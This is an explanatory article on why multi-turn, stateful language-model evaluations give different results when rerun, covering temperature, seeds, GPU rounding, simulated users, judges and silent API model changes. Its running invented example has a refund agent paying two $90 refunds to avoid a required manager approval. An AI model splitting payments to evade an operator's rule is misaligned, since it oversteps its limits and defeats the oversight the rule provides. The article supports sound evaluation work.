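# Reproducibility and branching in stateful multi-turn model evaluations

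## What can differ when a multi-turn evaluation is run twice

A multi-turn evaluation tests a large language model over a whole conversation or a task of many steps, rather than on a single question and answer. Companies and researchers use such tests to find out whether a model gives dangerous help, breaks its operator's rules or misuses its tools well into an exchange. The test is stateful, meaning that each step changes something, such as the message history or a row in a database, and the next step starts from there. This makes results hard to repeat. Two runs with the same settings can diverge after a few words and end with opposite verdicts.

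### One test, two endings

In an invented example, an online shop wants a language model to handle refunds, and requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100 on one order. An evaluator writes a scenario, which consists of the starting instructions, the setting and the tools. In this scenario, a customer has received broken headphones worth $180, a database holds the order, and one of the tools pays out refunds. The model being tested is the target model. A second model, the simulated user, writes the customer's messages. (Some evaluations instead use an auditor, a model that designs and steers the whole conversation and may also invent the tool results.) At the end, a judge, which can be a model, a program or a person, scores the conversation. Here the judge is a program that adds up the refunds on the order and checks for an approval.

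Both runs use the same settings. In the first run, the target model asks for the order number, looks up the order and explains that a manager has to approve the payment. The customer complains, the target model opens a ticket, and the judge records a pass. In the second run, the target model begins with "I'm so sorry, I can put this right for you today." The customer insists that it keep this promise. Three messages later, the target model pays two refunds of $90 each, and the judge records a failure.

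This judge checks only the database, not the conversation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can say it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. So two runs can match in what the target model wrote but differ in what it did, or the reverse.

### How a small difference spreads

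Write $x$ for the scenario, including the starting contents of the database, and $r_t$ for the target model's reply at turn $t$. Let $q_t$ be whatever arrives just before that reply, whether a customer's message or a tool's result. The history $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_t)$ is then everything the target model has in front of it when it writes reply $t$. The notation is close to that of Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn work. The probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ is a product over its turns:

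$$P(\tau \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t \mid x, h_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\; P(r_t \mid h_t)$$

At the first turn there is no earlier history, so $q_1$ depends only on the scenario. The first factor in each pair comes from the simulated user and the tools, and the second comes from the target model. Every factor is conditional on all the turns before it. In a test made of separate questions, an odd answer to question 3 does not affect question 4, but here, if reply 3 differs, the probabilities of everything from turn 4 onward change.

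*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one such split. Two runs of the same model on the same programming task produced 93 identical tokens (words or pieces of words) before one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Both ran at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the most likely next token and that many people expect to make runs identical.

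If each reply has a 3% chance of sending the conversation somewhere the first run did not go, a 20-turn conversation stays on course with probability $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. The probability is 86% for 5 turns and 22% for 50 turns.

The constant 3% is a crude assumption. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports that stability between runs varies a good deal with the difficulty of the task and with the model. Differences may also bunch near the start. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, with tools that always returned the same output for the same input, and found 60% of first differences in the first two steps. (The tasks were short, so there were not many later steps in which to differ.)

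Much also depends on what "materially" means. In Yagubyan's runs, the final text matched exactly less than 5% of the time, but the order of tool calls was mostly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tasks on which the tool sequence varied more had more failures, while variation in the details passed to each tool showed no such link. Conversations that diverge can also still reach the original verdict. If half of them do, the 20-turn figure for matching verdicts rises from 54% to about 77%.

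### Sources of variation

Six things can make the second run differ from the first:

- the random choice of tokens
- small numerical differences in the computation
- the simulated user
- the state of the environment
- the judge
- a change in the model or in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions

Token choice and numerical error can change the target model's replies even when everything else is held fixed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, under different temperatures and seeds (a seed is the number that starts a random-number generator). Each response was labelled as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. Even at temperature 0, about 5% to 12% of requests changed label across five seeds, partly because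 hardware rounding is not perfectly repeatable and partly because the judge was inconsistent. These were single requests, whereas a 20-turn conversation with the model has 20 points at which its reply can vary.

The simulated user is also a language model, so its output is random in the same way. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark of database agents, repeated dialogues from the same user instruction differed in length by one to three user turns on most tasks. Changing the model that simulates the user can have a larger effect. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent with seven simulated users on 375 customer-service tasks, and the agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. Each task was run once, so chance explains some of that 15-point spread, but probably not all of it. The simulated users' most common fault was volunteering information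 too early, for instance by giving a name and phone number in the opening message. In the refund test, a customer who volunteered the order number would remove the step in which the target model has to ask for it.

But *AppWorld-UL* (2026) also swapped the simulated user's model and found a standard deviation of only about 2 points in the agent's score. The effect of the swap presumably depends on how much the scenario leaves for the user to decide, so an evaluator has to measure it for each test.

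The environment can also change between runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model on one set of tasks under six limits on memory and processing power, and scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest settings. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) repeated the scoring of the same code patches on a second machine. The verdicts agreed on 99.49% of runs, but patches for one task passed all 42 runs on the first machine and none of the 42 on the second, where the logs contained database errors. Environments can change even when versions are pinned. In *ProbeID* (2026), a study of tools that agents call over a network, one tool's output changed because somebody had renamed a directory on the host, although the tool's version stayed the same.

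Scoring can change the environment. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark much like the refund example. To work out the right answer, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and applies the reference solution, and it never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the first score, but Chen's own software scored each conversation again after the session closed, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Over 4,320 conversations, the measured success rate was 94.3% before this error was corrected and 65.5% after.

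Evidence on how much a judge's verdicts vary between runs is mixed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge each pair of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close, so this rate is near the high end. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a multi-turn safety benchmark, scored identical outputs three times and found very little variation. Replacing the judge looks riskier than rerunning it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes judges that are reasonably consistent with themselves but disagree substantially with one another about what is safe. Even with a perfectly stable judge, results can vary because the conversation changes between runs. *AgentRewind* (2026) uses tasks judged by an ordinary program, and three runs from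 scratch gave the same verdict on only 48.8% to 90.2% of tasks, depending on the configuration.

The last source of difference is an unnoticed change to the test itself. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers can put a new version behind an old model name. Evaluators can also change the test by accident. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the system prompt, the template that wraps each message and the model's numerical precision can each shift a measured safety rate, even when every variant is one a careful researcher might have picked.

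### Three standards of repeatability

Whether a result repeats depends on what has to stay the same. Under the strictest standard, the second run must reproduce the first token by token. Under the next, individual conversations may differ, but the distribution of outcomes must be the same, so failures occur at the same rate. The loosest standard requires only the same conclusion, for example that the refund agent breaks the rule in fewer than 5% of conversations, or that it does so less often than its predecessor. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, but its loosest level concerns the meaning of single answers, whereas an evaluation's conclusion usually rests on many conversations.

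Someone debugging a failure wants identical text from each run. But this is a poor goal for measuring risk, because a system that always produces the same conversation shows the evaluator only one of the possible conversations. Joshi and colleagues argue that rare harmful completions are found only through repeated sampling, and they seem clearly right about this.

Two evaluations can reach different conclusions even when their results come from the same distribution. If the true failure rate and the threshold are both 5%, two evaluations with the same design will disagree about half the time. In a milder case, reported in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), 15 to 28 scoring criteria flipped between consecutive runs of an unchanged agent, and two of the runs scored 116 and 109. The default rule for adopting a change required a gain of one point on a single run, so noise alone could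 satisfy it. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical financial data three times and gave a yes-or-no conclusion each time. The stronger models reached the same conclusion all three times on 70% to 85% of the datasets. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, did so on 45% in one condition and 15% in the other.

An evaluation's conclusions can also stay the same when its scores change. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, running the evaluation on a second machine changed some of the gaps between agents, but not which agent was best or how the methods ranked.

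The Association for Computing Machinery defines reproducibility as a different team getting the same measurement "with stated precision" from the same procedure and system, and replicability as a different team getting it from a different system. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) notes that tests of commercial models fit neither definition well, since the model may have changed between runs. Stating the precision is still useful for these tests, because others can check a claim if the evaluator says beforehand how close two rates must be.

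### Four kinds of claim

One set of refund conversations could support four different statements, and each needs its own kind of repetition. Let $F(\tau)=1$ if conversation $\tau$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise.

The most common quantity to estimate is the failure rate over new conversations, $P(F=1)$, with scenarios drawn from a stated collection. Repeating this measurement requires regeneration, which means producing every conversation again from its scenario. If the claim covers scenarios outside the collection, the repetition also needs new scenarios.

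The failure rate given a fixed prefix is $P(F=1 \mid \text{prefix})$, where the prefix is the part of the conversation that the evaluator keeps. For example, the evaluator might restore the conversation and database to the point where the customer has just claimed that a supervisor already agreed, then generate many endings. The resulting rate can be far from the overall rate. If 30% of conversations fail from that point on, and one conversation in ten reaches it, those conversations add 3 percentage points to the overall rate. If the other conversations rarely fail, reporting 30% as "the failure rate" would overstate the problem several times over.

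The effect of changing one turn is a difference between two such rates:

$$P(F=1 \mid \text{edited prefix}) - P(F=1 \mid \text{original prefix})$$

Both terms require running the ending more than once. If a failure disappears after an edit to the supervisor line, a single run doesn't show that the edit removed it, because the failure might also have disappeared in a rerun without the edit.

One sound record of a failure shows that the target model can fail in that way, provided that the judge was right and the environment was working. A rerun that passes does not refute this. If the failure has a 1% chance of occurring in each conversation, there is about a 37% chance that it will not occur in any of 100 new conversations.

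Two standard measures of repeated attempts can differ widely: pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ do. (In a safety test, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is 1 minus pass^k.) One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures differ because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, so rerunning one scenario many times is a poor substitute for having many scenarios.

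The fifth question is what the rate measures. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a score supports a claim about the model only if the prompts, tools, judge and budget are fixed or matched. Otherwise it describes the whole system. The simulated user also limits the claim. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, and the simulated users were more cooperative and pushed back less. A test with them therefore doesn't show whether a refund agent would hold firm against an angry customer.

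### Static and interactive tests

The discussion so far has assumed an interactive test, in which the user's next message depends on what the target model has just written. In a static multi-turn test, the designers write the user's messages, or the entire history, in advance. Li and colleagues formally define a static test as a list of pairs $(h_t, y_t)$, each a stored history with a target answer, and an interactive test as one in which the next input is drawn from $P(q_{t+1} \mid h_t, r_t)$. Most earlier multi-turn benchmarks are static, according to *TurnFlow* (2026), which introduces an interactive benchmark.

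In the product formula, a static test replaces the user's factors with constants, which removes the simulated user as a source of variation. If the whole history is stored, only the last reply can vary. A static test is easy to repeat and estimates the failure rate given fixed prefixes. It cannot by itself give the failure rate over new conversations, because we don't know how often the target model would have reached those prefixes on its own.

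In an intermediate form, the user's lines are fixed but the target model writes its own replies between them, so a user's line may not fit the reply it follows. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a stored "yes" that stops making sense once the agent asks a different question. In the refund test, the customer's "yes" to "Is this the right order?" might become a "yes" to "Shall I close the complaint?" when the test is run again.

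A simulated user that improvises freely creates the opposite problem, because the task then changes with the model playing the user. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, attempts a compromise. It fixes the opening request, the user's persona at each turn and the facts that the user may reveal, but lets the simulated user choose which fact to raise next and how to phrase it.

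## Setting temperature and seeds, and measuring the variation that remains

Token choice is the one source of variation that seems to have an off switch. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the temperature $T$ controls how the scores turn into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature $T=1$, tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the top-scoring tokens, and at $T=0$ only the top one is chosen (greedy decoding). Many services also offer top-p, which restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

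Identical requests often get different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports on 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. The prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

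### Why temperature 0 still gives different text

The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals. Every logit is the result of a very large number of such sums.

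The operations that generate text on a graphics processor (GPU) almost never depend on which thread finishes first, so thread timing rarely explains why the order of addition changes between two identical requests. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, for example, gives bit-for-bit the same result each time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that a GPU runs many threads at once and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and corrects that explanation.

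A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. The standard computations are not batch-invariant, meaning that one request's result can depend on how many other requests share its batch. So the same request can get slightly different logits at a quiet hour than at a busy one.

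Usually this has no visible effect, because the top token is far enough ahead to stay on top. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked different words, and the two runs continued from different text.

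All 1,000 Feynman answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". That split accounts for only two versions of the text, so the other 78 came from later near-ties.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition is the same for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, it used one configuration for everything, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention, the operation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, was harder. A history of 1,000 tokens is usually too long for one core to handle efficiently, so the software has to split it. The standard method chooses the number of pieces based on how many cores are free. The new kernel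 fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software.

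Rounding in attention can also depend on what the server has cached, which matters especially for conversations. Servers usually cache intermediate results from earlier turns and compute only what is new. If the cache has been cleared, or if an evaluator submits a stored conversation all at once, the server processes the same text in different chunks, and standard kernels can round differently even when the batch size is the same. A batch-invariant system has to use the same arithmetic for the 1,000th token whether or not the previous 999 were cached.

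Joshi and colleagues list deterministic modes for two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and note that both still run noticeably slower in these modes. Evaluators can use these modes when they host an open model themselves. Evaluators who test a model over a company's API can't choose the kernels or see the batch size.

Even for a self-hosted model, batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical output only on the same hardware. Yuan and colleagues tested four open models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics set had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or just under three of the set's 30 problems. The length of its answers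 had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that did not write out long reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 2 points. Long reasoning gives small errors more chances to change a token, and reasoning models' top two candidates for the next token are often very close in probability.

Higher numerical precision greatly reduces divergence. On a larger mathematics set, over 90% of that reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in the 32-bit format FP32. FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026)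 aims for exact agreement between different types of GPU by building batch-invariant kernels only from a basic operation whose rounding follows a common standard.

### What a seed fixes

Above temperature 0, the software draws a random number for every token. In the simplest method, it assigns each candidate token a segment of the interval from 0 to 1, with length proportional to the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the random number. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not the probabilities, so rounding can still move the segment boundaries and change which token is picked.

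In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model continues "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499, and a rounding error swaps the two figures. The swap always changes the next word at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 with a fixed seed it does so only if the random number falls between 0.499 and 0.500, a 1 in 1,000 chance. A fixed seed therefore gives some protection at near-ties, but with sampling, rounding can change the word at any token where it moves the boundary between two words' probability ranges, not just at near-ties. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 1,000-token reply would have about a 63% chance of changing.

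At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so the seed has no effect. Larsen's runs with five seeds at temperature 0 were in effect five repeats of the same request, so the seeds did not cause the changes in the models' labels.

PyTorch, the library that much of this software runs on, has a setting that excludes algorithms known to vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues warn that output can still differ with this setting on. That would be expected if batch size is the main cause, since an algorithm can be repeatable at a given batch size and still produce a different result when the batch size changes.

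The target model's seed has no effect on the simulated user, the tools or the judge, so each of these needs its own seed. If one random-number generator serves a whole conversation, a reply that comes out one token longer uses one extra random number, and every later reply then gets different numbers. Giving each turn its own seed, computed from the conversation's number and the turn's number, prevents this. The seed has to include the conversation's number because otherwise every repeat of a scenario would use the same random numbers, and the repeats would look more alike than conversations with real customers do.

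### Models that ignore the settings

Evaluators who use hosted models often can't fully control variation in the output by setting the temperature and seed. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI has offered a seed parameter and a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes on its side, but it promised only "mostly consistent" output. Laban and Hayashi (2025) looked up the other large providers' advice in May 2025 for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Google described its output at temperature 0 as mostly deterministic, and Anthropic recommended sampling several times and comparing the answers.

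Some newer models don't let the caller change the temperature. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, documents that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. OpenRouter, another gateway, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that set these parameters succeed, but the parameters have no effect. It lists the same change for the older Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own interface may handle the parameters differently from these gateways, so the reference to check is the one for the route the evaluation uses.

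A silently ignored temperature setting is worse than an error, because the evaluator's log will record "temperature 0" for conversations that actually ran at the default. Anyone who compares them with another model's temperature-0 results will be comparing conversations run at different temperatures.

The same can happen with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort parameter for Claude 4.6 and newer models, but since then it has passed the value on. An evaluator who ran the same script in May and again in July may therefore have tested the model at two levels of effort.

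An evaluator can check whether the temperature parameter reaches the model by sending an open-ended request, such as one for a short story, 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If the two sets of responses are equally varied, the parameter probably isn't reaching the model.

### What happens over many turns

In the largest test of temperature 0 in agent tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on 500 programming tasks, using two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0 with nothing changed between repeats.

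Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce this spread for any of the models, and in some cases the spread grew. With one scaffold, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 to 1.2 at temperature 0. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this increase could easily be chance. But if temperature 0 removed most of the variation, the drop would have been obvious even with ten runs.

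The reason seems to be that the runs separate early. Pairs of runs from DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. The runs go on for thousands of tokens, so nearly all of the work happens after they split. From then on the two runs have different histories, and choosing the most likely token in each does nothing to bring them back together. Some of the variation may also come from the tools, since the experiment did not hold tool output and timing fixed.

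Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold, and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other. Devstral-2, a larger model, scored about the same at both temperatures. Testing DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 to get stable results would have underestimated the model by 11 to 15 points without making the results any more stable.

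Laban and Hayashi studied conversations rather than programming. Their method splits a task with a known answer into pieces called shards. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals at most one more shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and rephrasing it. Whenever the target model offers a full answer, a program or another model scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out.

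The same task can also be given to the model in a single message, so the method separates the difficulty of the task from the effect of the conversation. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower in the piece-by-piece version. The best runs were only moderately worse, and most of the loss came from greater variation between runs of the same task. The models tended to guess at missing facts, propose a solution too soon and then stick to it, which helps to explain why a small early difference can determine the outcome.

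Laban and Hayashi tested the effect of temperature on 40 tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, running every condition 20 times. They varied the temperatures of the target model and the simulated user separately. They measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a task's scores, averaged over tasks. Each run in this experiment scored either 0 or 100, so an unreliability of 30 means roughly that on 30% of the tasks, the model succeeded in more than a tenth of its runs and also failed in more than a tenth.

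| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| Piece by piece, simulated user at temperature 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Piece by piece, simulated user at temperature 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

When the whole task came in one message, setting the temperature to 0 removed more than half of GPT-4o-mini's unreliability and most of GPT-4o's. It helped much less in the piece-by-piece conversations, where an unreliability of about 30 remained even with the model and the simulated user both at temperature 0. For GPT-4o-mini, lowering the simulated user's temperature made more difference than lowering the model's own. With 40 tasks, each figure could be off by several points, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little, but the difference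 between the first row and the others is too large to be noise. Both models are old, and the exact figures won't carry over to current ones, but the explanation doesn't depend on the models being weak.

### How much safety verdicts change

How often the verdict changes matters most for a safety evaluation. The most direct evidence comes from Larsen's study of single harmful requests, in which, on average, 7.8% of requests received more than one label across five attempts at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0.

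The wording of responses changed much more often than the labels recording whether the model refused. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same response five times for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The label changed for only 5.1% of Llama's requests and 9.2% of Qwen's.

The identical responses also let Larsen check the judge's consistency. If all five responses to a request are identical but their labels differ, the difference must come from the judge. This happened for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0, and probably more, since the check works only when all five responses match. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

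A single Llama response at temperature 0 had the same label as the majority of five responses in 98.7% of cases. At temperature 1.0 the figure was 90.3%, and taking the majority of three responses raised it to 94.8%. These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The first version gave 94.2% to 97.7% for single responses, and articles that cite it will have the older numbers. All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because the responses being tested were among the five that made up the majority.

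The 98.7% figure means that one response at temperature 0 is a good guide to other responses at temperature 0. It doesn't measure how often the model will comply with customers who use it at temperature 1.0.

### Is deterministic output the right goal?

Thinking Machines Lab regards variation between identical requests as a bug, and rejects the view that a little more randomness is acceptable in a system that is already random. Part of its case comes from a training experiment in which small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them made the model's reward collapse partway through. Making the two agree exactly prevented the collapse, as did a statistical correction.

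Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view, and a formula shows how much their point about repeated sampling matters for safety tests. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability $q$, someone who asks $k$ times gets at least one with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 2% and $k$ is 32, this is about 48%. Greedy decoding gives only one answer, and if that answer is harmless, the measured risk is zero however many times the evaluator repeats the test. (One of the paper's results tables describes its values as "simulated", so I would not rely on its numbers. The formula doesn't need them.)

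The effect builds up over the turns of a conversation. Suppose that at the deployed temperature, the refund agent from the earlier example has a 4% chance in each reply of promising money it isn't allowed to pay out. About a third of ten-reply conversations then contain at least one such promise. If the most likely reply is always the cautious one, the test produces no failures at temperature 0.

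Greedy decoding can also overestimate risk. If 60% of a model's possible answers to a request are harmful, the greedy answer may well be one of them, and the test will then record a failure every time. Larsen found that Llama complied with the fewest harmful requests at temperature 1.0, perhaps because its answers became less coherent. A single greedy answer is a poor estimate of the rate of harmful answers, but the estimate can be too high or too low, so Joshi and colleagues go too far when they write that deterministic tests systematically underestimate risk.

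The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Most of the objections are to greedy decoding and to judging a model by one answer, and batch-invariant kernels require neither. An evaluator can use repeatable arithmetic and sample at temperature 1, with a different seed for each conversation, to get varied conversations that can each be reproduced exactly. Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that this works in practice. At temperature 0.7 with 32-bit arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the competition problems was identical in all six set-ups they compared. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

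An evaluator who only wants to estimate a failure rate has little need for repeatable arithmetic, and the computing time it takes is usually better used to run more conversations.

### Measuring the variation in a particular test

The first step is to copy the deployed product's settings, including temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and maximum reply length. If the product leaves a setting at its default, the test should too. When the settings are unknown, the provider's defaults are a better guess than temperature 0, which few chat products use.

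Next, the evaluator repeats identical requests. For the refund agent, the evaluator could take three stored histories, from the beginning, middle and end of a conversation, and request the next reply 20 times from each. It is best to spread the requests over different times of day, because requests sent together may run under the same server load. The share of replies that match exactly shows how much the text varies, and the share that get the same verdict shows how much that variation affects the results. Sending one unchanged reply to the judge 20 times measures the judge's own inconsistency. If the product runs above temperature 0, repeating the requests at temperature 0 (where the model allows it) gives a rough idea of how much variation comes from the computation alone.

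Then come whole conversations, run several times from the same scenario. Bjarnason and colleagues join everything in a run into one sequence of tokens, tool results included, and define the first divergence between runs $i$ and $j$ as

$$\tau_{\text{div}}(i,j)=\min\{k : t^i_k \neq t^j_k\}$$

where $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of run $i$. Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare. For each pair, the evaluator should note the turn in which the first difference occurs and who produced it: the target model, the simulated user or a tool. Timestamps and randomly generated order numbers have to come out first, or every pair will seem to diverge at the first tool result. The measure also assumes that the history only ever grows. If an agent summarises or deletes old messages to save space, the evaluator has to compare the full log instead of what the model was shown.

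At ordinary temperatures, the wording of two runs nearly always differs in the first reply, often within ten tokens, so it is more useful to find the first difference in actions. In two refund conversations, the model might make the same tool calls until turn 6, even though the wording differs from the third word of the greeting, and then open a ticket in one and pay out $90 in the other. Turn 6 is then the place to look for the cause of the different outcomes.

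To find the source of the variation, the evaluator can lower one temperature at a time, as Laban and Hayashi did, and check whether the runs take the same actions for longer before they differ, or whether the verdicts agree more often. If repeated requests from a stored history nearly always produce the same action but whole conversations still end differently, the simulated user or the tools are the more likely source, and changing the target model's temperature won't reduce the variation much.

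## Checking whether the model behind an API has changed

Repeated runs show how much a test's results vary only if the same model answers every time. An evaluator can ensure this for an open model by keeping a copy of the weights. With a hosted model, the evaluator specifies the model by name in an API request, and the company decides which system that name refers to.

### What can change while the name stays the same

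A provider can change any of these without renaming the model:

- the weights, if the name is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version
- the system prompt that the provider's own app adds to each conversation
- safety filters, which are separate programs that block requests or replies
- routing, the rules that decide which model or server handles a request
- numerical precision, since weights stored with fewer digits are cheaper to run
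- serving software and hardware, including compilers and kernels
- defaults, such as the reasoning effort or how much of its earlier reasoning the model gets back at each turn

A provider's app can include components that its API lacks, so one model name can refer to two different systems on the same day. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted towards mania or conspiracy theories. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand, and a script sent the same kind of conversation to the API. GPT-4o's severity-weighted count of harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, was 12.7 per turn over the API and 7.4 in the app. OpenAI had described the API versions as a way to test the models in ChatGPT.

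### Dated versions, aliases and fingerprints

A dated version is a model name tied to one release, often with the date in the name. An alias, such as a name ending in "latest", points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI wrote in its documentation that the alias gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT".

Kirgis and colleagues tested that alias in October 2025 and compared their scores with those from the original benchmark, run in August on the same 14 scenarios. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed. GPT-4o, tested over the API in both months, scored roughly the same each time, so a change in the test software is an unlikely explanation. The size of the reversal is uncertain because there were 14 conversations per condition, and it also depends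 on the judge. With GPT-5 as judge, the October ratio was around ten to one in favour of helpful behaviour, while the human graders' scores give about 2.6 to one.

Evaluators should use a dated version if they want to compare models or let others repeat the test. An alias is better for testing what customers currently get, but evaluators should then report the date of the test. Some services return the full name of the version that replied, which shows which version an alias pointed to.

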